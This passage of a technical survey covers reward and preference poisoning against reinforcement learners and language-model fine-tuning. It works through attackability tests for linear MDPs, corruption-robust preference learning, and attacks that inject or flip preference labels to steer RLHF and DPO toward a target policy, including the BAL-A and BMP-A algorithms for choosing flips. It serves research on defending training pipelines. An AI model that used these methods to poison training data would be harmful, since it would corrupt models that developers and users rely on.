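Robustness can also come from the environment. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) show this in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* for online learners whose rewards an attacker alters as they arrive. Mean rewards are again linear in known features, φ·θ, and all actions share the unknown parameter θ. The attacker wants the learner to choose a target action in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The total change to the rewards must also be sublinear, growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

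With this budget, the attacker can't keep changing the target action's reward for long. The learner will choose that action almost every time, so changing its reward each time would use budget in proportion to the number of rounds. The attacker has to leave the target's reward as it is and make the other actions look worse.

In one example, the true parameter is (1, 0), and the target has feature (0.4, 0) and a reward that must stay at 0.4. The attacker can pretend the parameter is some other (u, v), but 0.4u must equal 0.4, so u = 1 and the attacker can choose only v.

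| Action | Feature | True reward | Apparent reward under (1, v) | With v = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First rival | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5v | 0 |
| Second rival | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The attacker can make the first rival look worse than the target by setting v below −0.2. The second rival looks twice as good as the target for every v, so the attacker cannot impose the target at sublinear cost if that rival is available.

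An attacker may also be unable to make two rivals both look worse than the target, even if it could do so for either one alone. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the target has feature (0, 1), the rivals have (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true parameter is (1, 1). Keeping the target's reward at 1 fixes the parameter's second coordinate at 1. The rivals' apparent rewards then add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which exceeds the target's reward. Without the rival at (−1, 2), the attacker could present the parameter (−2, 1), which makes the remaining rival appear to have a reward of 0.

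Separate tabular entries do not give this protection. If each action has its own coordinate, the attacker can lower one rival action's reward without affecting any other estimate. Wang and colleagues conclude that such bandits are always attackable.

### A test for problems with many steps

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend the result to linear Markov decision processes with H steps. The attacker looks for a false reward parameter θ′ₕ for each step h and solves

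maximise m subject to

1. Q′ₕ(s, π_T(s)) ≥ Q′ₕ(s, a) + m
2. φ(s, π_T(s))·θ′ₕ = φ(s, π_T(s))·θₕ
3. ‖θ′ₕ‖ ≤ √d

for every step, every state s that the target policy can reach at that step, and every other action a. Q′ is the Q-value under the false rewards and d is the number of features.

The first constraint requires the target action's total reward, including later rewards, to exceed that of every other action by at least m. The second keeps the rewards along the target policy's path at their true values, so the attacker does not have to change any rewards while the learner follows the target. The third applies the same size limit to the false parameters as to the true ones. The problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve when there are finitely many states and actions.

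The theorem states that an attack of sublinear cost exists exactly when the largest possible margin, m*, is positive. In the one-step example, d is 2, so v can go down to −1. There, m* is 0.4 with only the first rival present and −0.4 with the second present.

If m* is positive, the attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, and each departure lowers the learner's apparent value by at least m*. A no-regret learner's total loss against the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Since the learner departs at most (total loss)/m* times, the attacker's total change to the rewards also grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

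For the other direction, the proof needs only one standard learner that resists the attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, an optimistic algorithm with no defence against corruption, and strengthen its regularisation over time. If an attack succeeded with little corruption, the learner's estimates along the target's path would depend mostly on true rewards. Those estimates would then satisfy the program with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts a negative m*. A separate argument covers m* = 0.

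Robustness in this sense applies to one target at a time. An attacker who would accept a slightly different policy can search similar targets for one with a positive margin. The theorem also doesn't rule out attacks whose total corruption grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Problems with separate reward entries are not always attackable when rewards have limits. For example, if a target action already has the lowest permitted reward, the attacker cannot push another action's reward below it. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that an earlier two-step tabular counterexample from Rangi and colleagues has an m* of −0.1.

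### Tests on learned features

Real tasks seldom come with features that make rewards and transitions linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore learned features for four simulated tasks with CTRL, a contrastive method that trains networks to tell real transitions from random ones. Because training varies from run to run, the same task was attackable with some learned features and robust with others. For each task, they collected 100 feature sets of each kind and ran the attack for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the learner's final behaviour matched the prediction.

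| Task | Behaviour the attacker wants | Predicted attackable: attack succeeded | Predicted robust: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Miss the goal | 98% | 93% |
| Half-cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain car | Climb the wrong hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

The total amount by which the attacker changed the rewards followed the same pattern. It levelled off in every case predicted to be attackable, but did not level off in 92% to 100% of the cases predicted to be robust.

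These numbers support the test as a prediction about a given set of features. They are weaker evidence about the tasks, since each task produced both verdicts. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also caution that a robust verdict may not hold for the original environment. The researchers obtained the two kinds of features partly by stopping CTRL early and tuning it by hand. Poorly trained features could make any policy hard to learn, including the attacker's, and the experiments do not distinguish this from robustness.

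The verdict is also sensitive to errors when m* is close to zero. On synthetic problems with 20 states and 10 features, the largest amount of noise in the reward parameters left at least 98% of verdicts unchanged when m* was more than 0.1 away from zero. When m* was closer to zero, only 60% stayed the same. Even low levels of noise in the features often reversed the verdict.

### What carries over to a fixed dataset

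The 2026 theorem concerns online learners, and two parts of it do not carry over to a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, the learner does not keep sampling the target action, so it gets no new, true rewards to keep its estimate of that action accurate. The number of records also does not grow, so a sublinear bound on the attacker's total reward changes has no meaning. The attacker changes the rewards once and may lower the target action's reward along with all the others.

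This reverses the conclusion about the one-step example. If the attacker can make the learner fit the parameter (−0.25, −0.15), the target looks worth −0.1 and both rivals −0.2, so the target ranks first. It also reverses the conclusion about the three-action example of Wang and colleagues, because the parameter (0, −1) makes the target look worth −1 and each rival −2.

The attacker can succeed without changing the target's records. Suppose the target and the rival at (0.8, 0) have equally many records, and the learner fits θ by least squares. If the attacker changes that rival's rewards from 0.8 to −0.45, and those of the rival at (0.5, 0.5) to −0.2, the learner obtains θ = (−0.25, −0.15). It then values the target at −0.1, although the target's recorded rewards are all 0.4. This error would not occur with a tabular learner, so shared features can help an offline attacker as well as hinder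 one.

Honest records of the target can partly replace repeated sampling. If the target had 9,800 records and the rival at (0.8, 0) only 200, the attacker would have to write a reward of about −12.5 in each of the rival's records. Limiting the range of rewards also helps. If every recorded reward must lie between 0 and 1, the fitted u in this example cannot be negative, so this rival never looks worse than the target.

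The limit on which rewards the learner can represent does carry over. If we add a fourth action with feature vector (0, 0), the target at (0.4, 0) is halfway between this action and the rival at (0.8, 0), so its estimated reward is always the average of theirs and can never exceed both. Even an attacker who rewrites the whole dataset cannot make the target the single best action. The same holds in any one-step linear problem where the target's feature vector is a weighted average of other actions' vectors, which is never the case when each action has its own tabular entry.

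Ma and colleagues found a similar limit in an offline control problem, where a learner fits a quadratic cost to 400 records of a moving vehicle. The learner's policy is always a linear function of the vehicle's position and speed, and it must also be optimal for some cost of the assumed form, so the attacker can choose only among such policies. Within that set, a small change to the rewards was enough to make the vehicle head for a different destination. The change had length 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the recorded rewards.

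Ordinary pessimism can weaken the protection that averages provide. In linear problems the usual penalty is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the action's feature vector and Λ summarises the recorded features. This penalty is not linear in φ. With three actions whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and equally many records of each, the third action's estimated reward is always the average of the other two, but its penalty is only about 63% as large as either of theirs. If an attacker sets every reward to zero, the actions differ only in their penalties, so the pessimistic learner picks the third action.

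## Learning a reward pessimistically from corrupted preferences

Preference data contain no recorded rewards, so a learner cannot directly apply the penalties for false rewards. Instead, Mandal and colleagues fit a reward model to the labels. When the data have only partial coverage, they also identify which other reward functions could be true if a fraction ε of the pairs is corrupted, and look for a policy that does well under all of them.

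### What comparisons reveal

A label is a single bit, so an attacker cannot give it an extreme value. In the Bradley-Terry model, its pull on the estimated reward difference is also at most 1, because the pull equals 1 minus the probability that the current estimate gives to that label.

When one response is clearly better, a preference label carries little information about how much better it is. If two responses differ by 5 in reward, people choose the worse one 0.7% of the time, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in that rate changes the estimated difference by about 0.15. Mandal and colleagues use κ for the largest ratio of the error in the estimated difference to the error in the rate. κ is about 5 if reward differences never exceed 1, and about 150 if they can reach 5.

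Comparisons also reveal only differences. Suppose that a dataset compares responses A and B 5,000 times and C and D 5,000 times, but never compares A or B with C or D. All four responses are common in the data, yet nothing in the data shows whether A is better than C. The data must therefore cover differences between trajectories, which the following matrix measures:

Σ_diff = average of (φ(τ) − φ(τ′))(φ(τ) − φ(τ′))ᵀ

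Here φ(τ) lists the features of all the steps in trajectory τ. The learner still needs ordinary coverage of states and actions to estimate the transitions.

### Fitting the reward to the labels that fit best

When the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space, the method has five steps.

1. Split the pairs at random into three equal parts.
2. Use the first part for a robust estimate of Σ_diff.
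3. Use this estimate to rescale the feature differences in the second part, so that they vary about equally in every direction, and filter out the outliers.
4. Fit the reward parameter θ to the remaining pairs by trimmed maximum likelihood.
5. Run R-LSVI, the corruption-robust offline learner, on the third part with the fitted rewards.

Trimmed maximum likelihood chooses θ together with the subset of pairs that it explains best:

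maximise Σ log P_θ(label) over θ and over all subsets containing a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs

This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the algorithm alternates between dropping the fraction ε of labels that are least likely under the current θ and refitting θ to the rest. It stops when the likelihood improves by less than ε². It starts from θ = 0, where every label has probability 1/2, so the first set of labels it drops is arbitrary. Alternation alone handles false labels but not false trajectories, so the filter runs first.

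### When the false labels agree

Trimming, like the label weights in the Robust Decision Transformer, can discard honest labels once false ones dominate a comparison. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 pairs compare y with y′, and an attacker flips 100 of the 150 wins for y. The 50 remaining wins for y are honest, but they now fit worst. If the learner drops them, y′ wins every remaining comparison and its estimated lead over y becomes as large as the model allows.

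Even deleting exactly the 100 flipped labels would not restore the original estimate. The attacker flipped only wins for y, so 50 wins would remain for each response.

Trimming helps when false labels stay in the minority. If 500 pairs compare the two responses and y wins 375, the same 100 flips reduce its wins to 275 and its estimated lead from 1.10 to 0.20. Dropping 100 wins for y′ then raises the lead to 0.79. But on uncorrupted data, dropping 100 of the 125 wins for y′ would raise the estimate from 1.10 to 2.71, because it would remove genuine minority judgements.

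The theorem does not apply to the example with 200 pairs because the example fails the theorem's coverage condition. Mandal and colleagues require ξ, which measures how much the comparisons vary in the least-covered direction, to be at least 5ε, or 5% here. If each comparison has its own feature, ξ is roughly the share of the rarest comparison, and the 200 pairs make up only 2% of the comparisons.

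The proof bounds the combined influence of the false labels that survive trimming and shows that the honest pairs outweigh it when ξ is large enough, so trimming doesn't have to find the false labels. If the attacker can only flip labels, ordinary logistic regression without trimming has an error of the same order in ε/ξ, because each flip changes the total influence by a bounded amount. Good coverage therefore contributes more to robustness here than trimming does.

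### The worst reward that still fits the data

With weaker coverage, the fitted θ̂ may be far from the true parameter in directions that the comparisons hardly touch. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep every θ of permitted size whose average log-likelihood on the corrupted data is at most ζ below that of θ̂, where

ζ = 6εH√d + 2(d/N) log(HN/δ)

The first term allows for false pairs, and the second allows for sampling error. Only the second vanishes as the number of pairs N grows. With high probability, the set contains the true reward.

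In the example with 200 pairs, y's true lead is 1.10, but the estimate after the attack is −1.10. The average log-likelihood of the true value is only 0.011 below that of the estimate. With ε = 1%, ζ is at least 0.06, which is larger than this gap, so both values stay in the set and the learner treats the comparison as undecided.

The learner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case gain over a reference policy:

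maximise over π the minimum over θ in the set of [ V^π(θ) − V^ref(θ) ]

V^π(θ) is the value of policy π under the reward θ. Subtracting the reference value removes the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine. Copying the reference policy gives a gain of 0 under every reward, so if the true reward is in the set, the policy with the highest worst-case gain is at least as good as the reference. For the same reason, when the comparisons don't settle which of two responses is better, the learner keeps the one the reference produces. If that is y, the learner keeps the better response despite the attack, but if it is y′, the learner keeps the worse one.

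To find this policy, the algorithm uses gradient descent to search for the reward under which the best policy gains least. This requires the gradient of the best value with respect to θ. R-LSVI returns only a policy and a value estimate, so the algorithm approximates the gradient by comparing the estimates for randomly chosen rewards near θ. If each estimate has an error f and the nearby rewards lie at a distance m, the gradient has an error of order f/m + m. Choosing m to minimize this error reduces it to order √f. Since f is of order √ε, the final error is of order ε^(1/4).

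A second version of the algorithm avoids this loss. The slope is the average of the features that the best policy visits, and Mandal and colleagues build a new offline learner that returns this average, using robust averages throughout. The error is then of order √ε.

The last step of both versions trains a policy on the least favourable reward, but that policy can still do badly in the worst case. Suppose the reference action A has reward 0, the comparisons put B's reward at 0.5, and nobody has compared C with anything. The search for the least favourable reward only has to lower C's reward to 0.5, because lowering it further does not reduce the best policy's gain. Training on the resulting reward may therefore return C, regardless of C's true reward. The published proof rules this out with an inequality between minima that does not hold in general.

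R-LSVI penalizes scarce records, so it might still reject C, but the general theorem does not require the offline learner to have such a penalty. For the version with direct slopes, a standard remedy is to keep every policy found during the search and draw one at random for each run. In this example, almost all of those policies would choose B.

### Three rates and their conditions

These are the guarantees as Mandal and colleagues state them in the revision of July 2026, leaving out constants, logarithms and sampling error.

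| What the data must cover | Loss against the target policy | Calls to the offline learner |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction of difference (ξ) | (H³ + √(Hd)) · ε^(1−o(1)) / ξ | 1 |
| The difference between the target and reference policies (α) | H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) | H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ |
| The same difference, and the target policy's average features (ν) | νκH²d^(3/2)√ε | 1/(εν) |

Here ε^(1−o(1)) means ε · exp(√log(1/ε)), which is nearly linear when ε is very small. But at ε = 1% it is about 0.086, not far below √ε = 0.1. The full theorem also has a factor of e^(2L), where L limits the length of a trajectory's feature vector and can be as large as √H. For H = 20 steps, this factor can reach about 7,700, which makes the bound useless at realistic contamination levels.

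Strictly speaking, no linear Markov decision process meets the full-coverage condition. The probabilities φ(s, a)·μ(s′) of all next states s′ add up to 1. So if w is the sum of the vectors μ(s′), then φ(s, a)·w equals 1 for every state and action, and no two trajectories differ in the direction w. This is harmless because moving θ in this direction adds the same constant to every reward, which does not change the ranking of policies. The condition only needs to hold for the other directions.

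For the ε^(1/4) guarantee, α is the largest ratio, over all directions, of how much the target and reference policies differ to how much the recorded pairs differ. R-LSVI needs a similar condition on states and actions. The number of calls is prohibitive, of order 10¹¹ with one step, ten features and ε = 1%.

The √ε guarantee needs far fewer calls but uses a stricter measure of coverage. If each action has its own feature, ν grows roughly as the inverse square of the target action's share of the data. For an action with a 2% share, that is about 2,500, compared with 50 for a measure based on the inverse share. Mandal and colleagues note that the two kinds of condition are not directly comparable in general.

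The evidence is almost entirely theoretical. The paper's conclusion mentions preliminary simulations in a grid world and leaves tests on language models to future work.

### Several agents with separate preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to n agents acting in the same environment. Each pair of trajectories now has n labels, one for each agent's preference. As in the single-agent case, the attacker may rewrite up to a fraction ε of the samples, including all n labels on each.

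The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. It measures how far a policy falls short by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change. For each agent, it fits a reward by trimmed maximum likelihood and derives high and low estimates of that reward. It then scores a joint policy by comparing an optimistic value for each agent's best deviation with a pessimistic value for keeping to the policy.

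With full coverage, the gap is of order nε^(1−o(1)). With unilateral coverage, where the data cover one equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, the gap is of order n√ε. Covering only the equilibrium is not enough, because the learner must also determine that no agent gains by deviating. In a one-step game with five agents and ten actions each, unilateral coverage requires data on 46 of the 100,000 joint actions.

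Both methods are computationally intractable. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the agents and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. They give a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for these equilibria that keeps the √ε rate. They present their contributions as guarantees, not experimental results.

### Overoptimisation, random noise and chosen corruption

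Pessimism in preference learning is usually meant to prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy trained against a fitted reward model tends to find responses that the model scores too highly, often because they are unlike those in the data. This can happen even if nobody has corrupted the labels. Pessimism discourages such responses, but it does not make the learner rely less on the labels of familiar ones.

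*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of pessimism with a treatment of false labels and a penalty on long answers. Its method for fixed datasets, DPO-COV, adds three terms to DPO. One subtracts a small amount of reward for each token of a response. Another, the pessimistic term, raises the probability of the responses labelled as preferred, so a flipped label makes this term, too, favour the worse response.

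The remaining term deals with corruption. Chen and colleagues assume that pair i has an unknown noise value ξᵢ, which shifts the odds of its label:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + ξᵢ )

The learner estimates these values with a penalty of λ times their total size. Solving for ξᵢ shows that this caps each label's influence at λ instead of 1. With λ = 0.7, the setting in the main experiment, the cap affects only labels that contradict the fitted reward by more than 0.85.

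The attacker in this model is weaker than the one Mandal and colleagues consider, because the label is still drawn at random after the shift. An attacker who chooses 100 of the 200 comparisons in advance and makes y′ win them all overturns only about 75 wins for y, so the estimate moves to −0.51 instead of −1.10.

The error bound grows with √(Σ|ξᵢ|/N), so a constant share of corrupted pairs leaves an error that more data does not remove. The theorem also requires λ to be at least σ(R), where R is the range of the rewards. Under that condition, no label can contradict a permitted reward strongly enough to reach the cap, so every estimated ξᵢ is zero. The theorem therefore bounds the damage from corruption but does not show that estimating the noise reduces that damage.

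In the offline experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, a public preference dataset, and measured how often its answers beat those of a GPT-4 model, after correcting for length. The full method won 7.61% of the time, compared with 7.30% for the length penalty alone, 7.04% for the noise term alone, 6.29% for ordinary DPO and 5.50% for pessimism alone. They do not report adding false labels, so the experiment tests the method on any errors already in the dataset, not on an attack.

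*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) addresses unreliable preferences without assuming a particular noise model. Its method, DPO-PRO, takes an estimated probability q that one response is better and trains on the least favourable probability within a distance √(ρq(1 − q)) of q. This discourages confident policies where preferences are close. If the dataset has only one yes-or-no label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the distance is zero and the method is identical to ordinary DPO unless the designer first softens the labels.

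In the main test, Kim and colleagues mixed each preference probability with its reverse. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, with a reward model judging each comparison.

| | No noise | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

With 60% of the labels reversed, most of them are wrong, so a method that learns less from them does better. The version with ρ = 0.1 scored best in that column and worst in the other two. At 30%, ordinary DPO did better than every version of DPO-PRO.

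The comparison of y and y′ shows why none of this implies protection against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. The next table gives the estimated lead of y when 1% of all labels are flipped, either at random or all in this comparison. The confidence interval represents ordinary pessimism, the correction for random flips comes from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, and the last two rows isolate the parts of DPO-COV and DPO-PRO that handle unreliable labels.

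| | Honest labels | Random flips | 100 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 1.10 | 1.07 | −1.10 |
| End of the 95% confidence interval nearest zero | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.78 |
| Correction for random flips | 1.13 | 1.10 | −1.13 |
| Noise term of Chen and colleagues, λ = 0.7 | 1.19 | 1.15 | −1.19 |
| Worst-case preference of Kim and colleagues, ρ = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | −0.46 |

Every method handles the random flips, because they leave the honest majority in place. The chosen flips create a new majority for y′, which every method treats as evidence about the true preference and therefore ranks y′ first.

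The confidence set of Mandal and colleagues allows for false labels concentrated on one comparison, but it also makes the learner ignore much of the evidence from honest labels. At ε = 1%, an attacker can reverse a preference of 75% to 25% only if the comparison accounts for fewer than about 400 of the 10,000 pairs. The slack ζ is so large that the learner needs at least 4,600 pairs of that comparison, nearly half of the dataset, before it can rely on the same preference.

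## Flipped and injected preferences against DPO and RLHF

DPO and RLHF both penalise a policy for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty limits how far a given set of labels can move the policy, but not in which direction.

### What the reference policy limits

Suppose that 100 comparisons all set response A against response B, and that A wins 80 of them. Let t be the amount by which training raises the log-odds of A over B above their value under the reference policy. The DPO loss is then

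−80 log σ(βt) − 20 log σ(−βt)

The DPO loss is lowest where σ(βt) = 0.8, so t = ln 4/β, which is 1.39 at β = 1 and 13.9 at β = 0.1. RLHF gives the same policy here because the reward model scores A higher by ln 4, and the KL penalty converts that difference into a shift of ln 4/β.

An attacker who flips 30 of A's wins leaves A and B with 50 wins each. The shift is then zero, so the policy returns to the reference at any β. After 60 flips, B has 80 wins and the shift is −ln 4/β, which fully reverses the original shift.

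Reversed labels have a larger effect when β is smaller. If the reference policy produces A a million times as often as B, the reversed labels make B about as likely as A at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 they make B only about four times as likely as it was before.

The limit disappears when the labels are unanimous. If B wins all 100 comparisons, the loss keeps falling as the policy moves further towards B, and no finite shift minimises it. The same happens when each pair of responses appears only once in the dataset, because a single label is always unanimous. Keeping the policy near the reference then requires another constraint, such as early stopping or a further penalty. The two theoretical attack papers discussed next add the penalty ½λ‖θ − θ_ref‖², where θ and θ_ref are the parameters of the policy and of the reference.

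Both papers also assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to exp(ψ(x, y)·θ). The features ψ are fixed vectors of length at most 1. A preference pair then affects training through v, the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The example has a single feature, and v is 1 when A is preferred and −1 when B is preferred.

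### How many pairs an attacker has to inject

An attacker who can only add comparisons of A and B needs 60 new wins for B to erase the preference and 300 to reverse it. Nika and colleagues study the general problem, where the attacker can find two responses with any feature difference and so has to work out which pair is most effective to add.

For RLHF with a linear reward, let ω† be the reward parameter that leads to the target policy, and let u be the lead that ω† gives to the preferred response of an added pair. Along the direction of ω†, this pair pulls the reward estimate with strength u/(1 + e^u). If u is small, the two responses hardly differ and the label has little leverage. If u is large, the model already expects the label and learns little from it. The pull is strongest at u ≈ 1.28, where it equals ξ ≈ 0.28. The attacker can therefore add identical copies of one pair, and the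 number of copies needed is

|ω†·∇ℓ(ω†)| / ξ

where ∇ℓ(ω†) is the gradient of the reward model's loss on the honest data, taken at the target. For the full reversal at β = 1 this gives 299 pairs, so the free choice of features saves only one pair out of 300.

The choice of features matters more when the attacker wants a small change. If the attacker wants B only barely ahead, the formula's count falls towards zero, but the added responses would have to differ enormously. Limits on feature length prevent this, so one of the theorems requires ω† to have a length of at least 0.64 in one-step problems. If the largest possible feature difference is 2, putting B barely ahead takes just over 30 pairs instead of just over 60.

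The next table gives the main bounds for one-step problems with n honest pairs, leaving out rounding and the attacker's tolerance. Here θ† is the parameter of the target policy and d is the distance between θ† and θ_ref. In RLHF, λ is the weight of a similar penalty on the reward parameters.

| | No honest pairs | n honest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF: this many added pairs are enough | λ‖ω†‖²/ξ | (λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖)/ξ |
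| DPO: the attacker needs at least this many | λd²/ξ | λd²/ξ − n |

Without honest pairs, the DPO number is also enough. When there are honest pairs, Nika and colleagues give an upper bound for DPO that grows with nβ + λ. These upper bounds can be loose. For the full reversal, the RLHF bound is 996 pairs, over three times the number that suffices.

Without a KL penalty, RLHF learns a deterministic policy that is optimal for the fitted reward. The attacker must therefore make the fitted reward favor the target policy, by a margin, over every policy that differs from it in one state. The number of poisoned preference pairs sufficient to do this grows with the number of honest preference pairs and the number of state-action pairs, but it is zero if the honest data already produce such a reward.

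In their work on label flips, Yang and colleagues conclude from these results that an injection attack needs a number of pairs proportional to the dataset's size. That holds in the example, where the attacker has to add three pairs for every honest one. The general bounds do not prove it, because the terms that grow with n appear only in the upper bounds, and the lower bound for DPO falls as n grows.

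### Whether DPO stays closer to the reference

Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the target is from the reference policy, the more DPO tends to stay close to the reference under attack, compared with RLHF. A simplified derivation of the lower bound explains why. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the gradient of the quadratic penalty and the gradient from the preference pairs cancel. Measured along the line from θ_ref to θ†, the penalty contributes λd² and each pair at most ξ, so a dataset of N pairs can produce the target only if Nξ ≥ λd². The bound subtracts the n honest pairs because, in the best case for the attacker, they all already support the target.

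β does not appear in this argument. The resistance comes from λ, and the DPO loss in its usual form has no such penalty. With λ = 0 the lower bound is zero or negative, so it gives DPO no protection at all.

With a positive λ and no honest data, the difference between DPO and RLHF can be large. If the reward and the policy use the same features, ω† equals β(θ† − θ_ref). At β = 0.1 and equal λ, DPO then requires 100 times as many pairs as suffice for RLHF, because the penalty applies to the policy's parameters in DPO and to the much smaller reward parameters in RLHF.

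Honest data weaken the conclusion. The comparison proves that DPO is harder to attack only if

λ(d² − ‖ω†‖²) > n(0.28 + 2‖ω†‖)

With 10,000 honest pairs, λ = 10 and β = 0.1, d must exceed about 203. For two responses whose features differ by 1 in the direction of the target, a distance of 203 shifts the log-odds by 203. A shift of 14 already changes the odds by a factor of a million. When d is smaller than about 203, the theorem does not establish which method is easier to attack, because it compares a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for RLHF.

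### The fixed effect of a flip

An attacker who flips labels has to work with the comparisons that exist. Yang and colleagues show that, for a log-linear policy, each flip has an effect that is simple to calculate. The loss on a pair with feature difference v is −log σ(z), with z = βv·(θ − θ_ref). Its gradient before and after the flip is

before: −β σ(−z) v

after: β σ(z) v

Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly βv for any θ. As the policy agrees more with the honest label, that label's gradient shrinks in magnitude and the flipped label's gradient grows by the same amount, so the two magnitudes have a constant sum.

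The attacker can therefore plan the whole attack before training starts. Let g† be the gradient of the loss on honest data, including the quadratic penalty, at the target parameter θ†. Training on the flipped data ends at θ† if the gradient there is zero, so the attacker looks for the smallest set F of pairs with

Σ βvᵢ = −g†, summed over the pairs i in F

In the example at β = 1, the gradient at the full reversal has size 60 and each flipped win for A reduces it by 1, so cancelling it takes 60 flips, as found above.

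With many features, this is an NP-hard subset-selection problem, so no known method solves every case quickly. An approximate solution can be good enough, because if the gradient left over at θ† has length e, the learned parameter lies within e/m of θ†, where m measures how strongly the loss curves.

An attacker cannot reach some target policies by flipping labels alone. With the quadratic penalty, the learned parameter can differ from θ_ref only in directions that the recorded comparisons cover, and moving the policy in any other direction requires injecting new comparisons. Flips can still change the probability of responses that nobody has compared, because responses share features.

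### The effect of β

A feature difference has length at most 2, so each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. They add that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed g† may take more flips.

For a given target policy, however, g† is not fixed. Its main part is a sum of terms that are also proportional to β, so this factor cancels. The remaining β, inside σ(z), has the opposite effect. At a small β, a given change of policy corresponds to a smaller imbalance in the labels, so the attacker has less to change. Only the penalty term λ(θ† − θ_ref) is independent of β, and canceling it takes more flips as each flip gets weaker.

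The example shows both effects. At both values of β, the target is a policy that is four times less favourable to A than the reference.

| Flips needed, out of 100 comparisons | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 60 | 34 |
| λ = 1 | 62 | 48 |
| λ = 5 | 67 | out of reach |

Without the quadratic penalty, lowering β reduces the number of flips the attack needs. Yang and colleagues' remark holds in this example once λ exceeds about 2.1. At λ = 5 and β = 0.1, the attack would need 103 flips, but A has only 80 wins to flip. Lowering β to let the policy learn more from preferences therefore also makes most targets easier to reach by flipping, unless a separate penalty constrains the policy.

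### Certificates against a limited number of flips

The same geometry can prove that no set of K flips reaches a target. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the vectors βvᵢ, B the length of the longest column, and μ the coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. If the attacker accepts a leftover gradient of length e, either of these conditions rules out every attack with K flips or fewer:

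‖g†‖ − e > √K · ‖V‖

(‖g†‖ − e)² > B² ( K + μK(K − 1) )

Here ‖V‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The second condition reflects how the length of a sum of vectors depends on their directions. The sum of K vectors of equal length is K times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only √K times as long if they are all at right angles to each other.

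The full reversal in the example takes at least 60 flips. The simple bound of ‖g†‖/(2β) rules out doing it with 29, the first condition rules out 35, and the second rules out 59. The second condition is exact here because all the comparisons lie along one line. It will often be weak on real datasets, because μ is a maximum and a single pair of near-duplicate comparisons brings μ close to 1.

Like the test for linear decision processes, each certificate covers only one target. It also requires the gradient on honest labels, which a defender who has only the poisoned dataset cannot compute. That defender can still compute COPA's action certificates.

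### Two ways of finding the flips

Yang and colleagues give two algorithms for the attacker. The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) first lets each label flip any whole number of times, which turns the task into finding the lattice point nearest a target. Standard lattice methods solve this approximately. Since a label can really flip only once, BAL-A adds a penalty of M² times the sum of the squared flip counts. A large M discourages counts above 1, but it can also make flipping no labels look like the best solution. No single M works for every dataset, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of pairs.

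The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) is a greedy algorithm. At each step it picks the pair whose vector best aligns with the gradient still to be cancelled, then subtracts that vector from the gradient. It stops after K flips or when little of the gradient remains. BMP-A provably finds the flips in the true solution if μ is small enough relative to their number.

The published selection rule uses the absolute value of the alignment, so it can choose a pair whose flip moves the gradient the wrong way. In the example, it would rate all 100 comparisons equally, including the 20 that B already wins. A rule that accounted for the sign might do more damage with the same budget.

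Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit discussions. They selected some pairs at random, calculated the gradient that flipping them would cancel, and checked whether the algorithms could recover the selection. On 50 pairs with seven planted flips, both algorithms found all seven, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in 0.00014 seconds. On 401 pairs with ten planted flips, BMP-A did better when the researchers chose the pairs to be dissimilar (μ = 0.26) than when they chose them at random (μ = 0.81). The theory guarantees recovery of only two flips for the dissimilar pairs and one for the random pairs.

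Every target was reachable because the flips were planted. The tests therefore show that an attacker can find a small set of flips if one exists, but not that one exists for a policy the attacker would want. The policy trained on the recovered flips was about 0.012 away from the one trained on the planted flips, but this distance is hard to interpret because it hardly changed when BAL-A failed to find the planted flips. The distance of 0.224 between policies trained with and without the seven flips is more informative.

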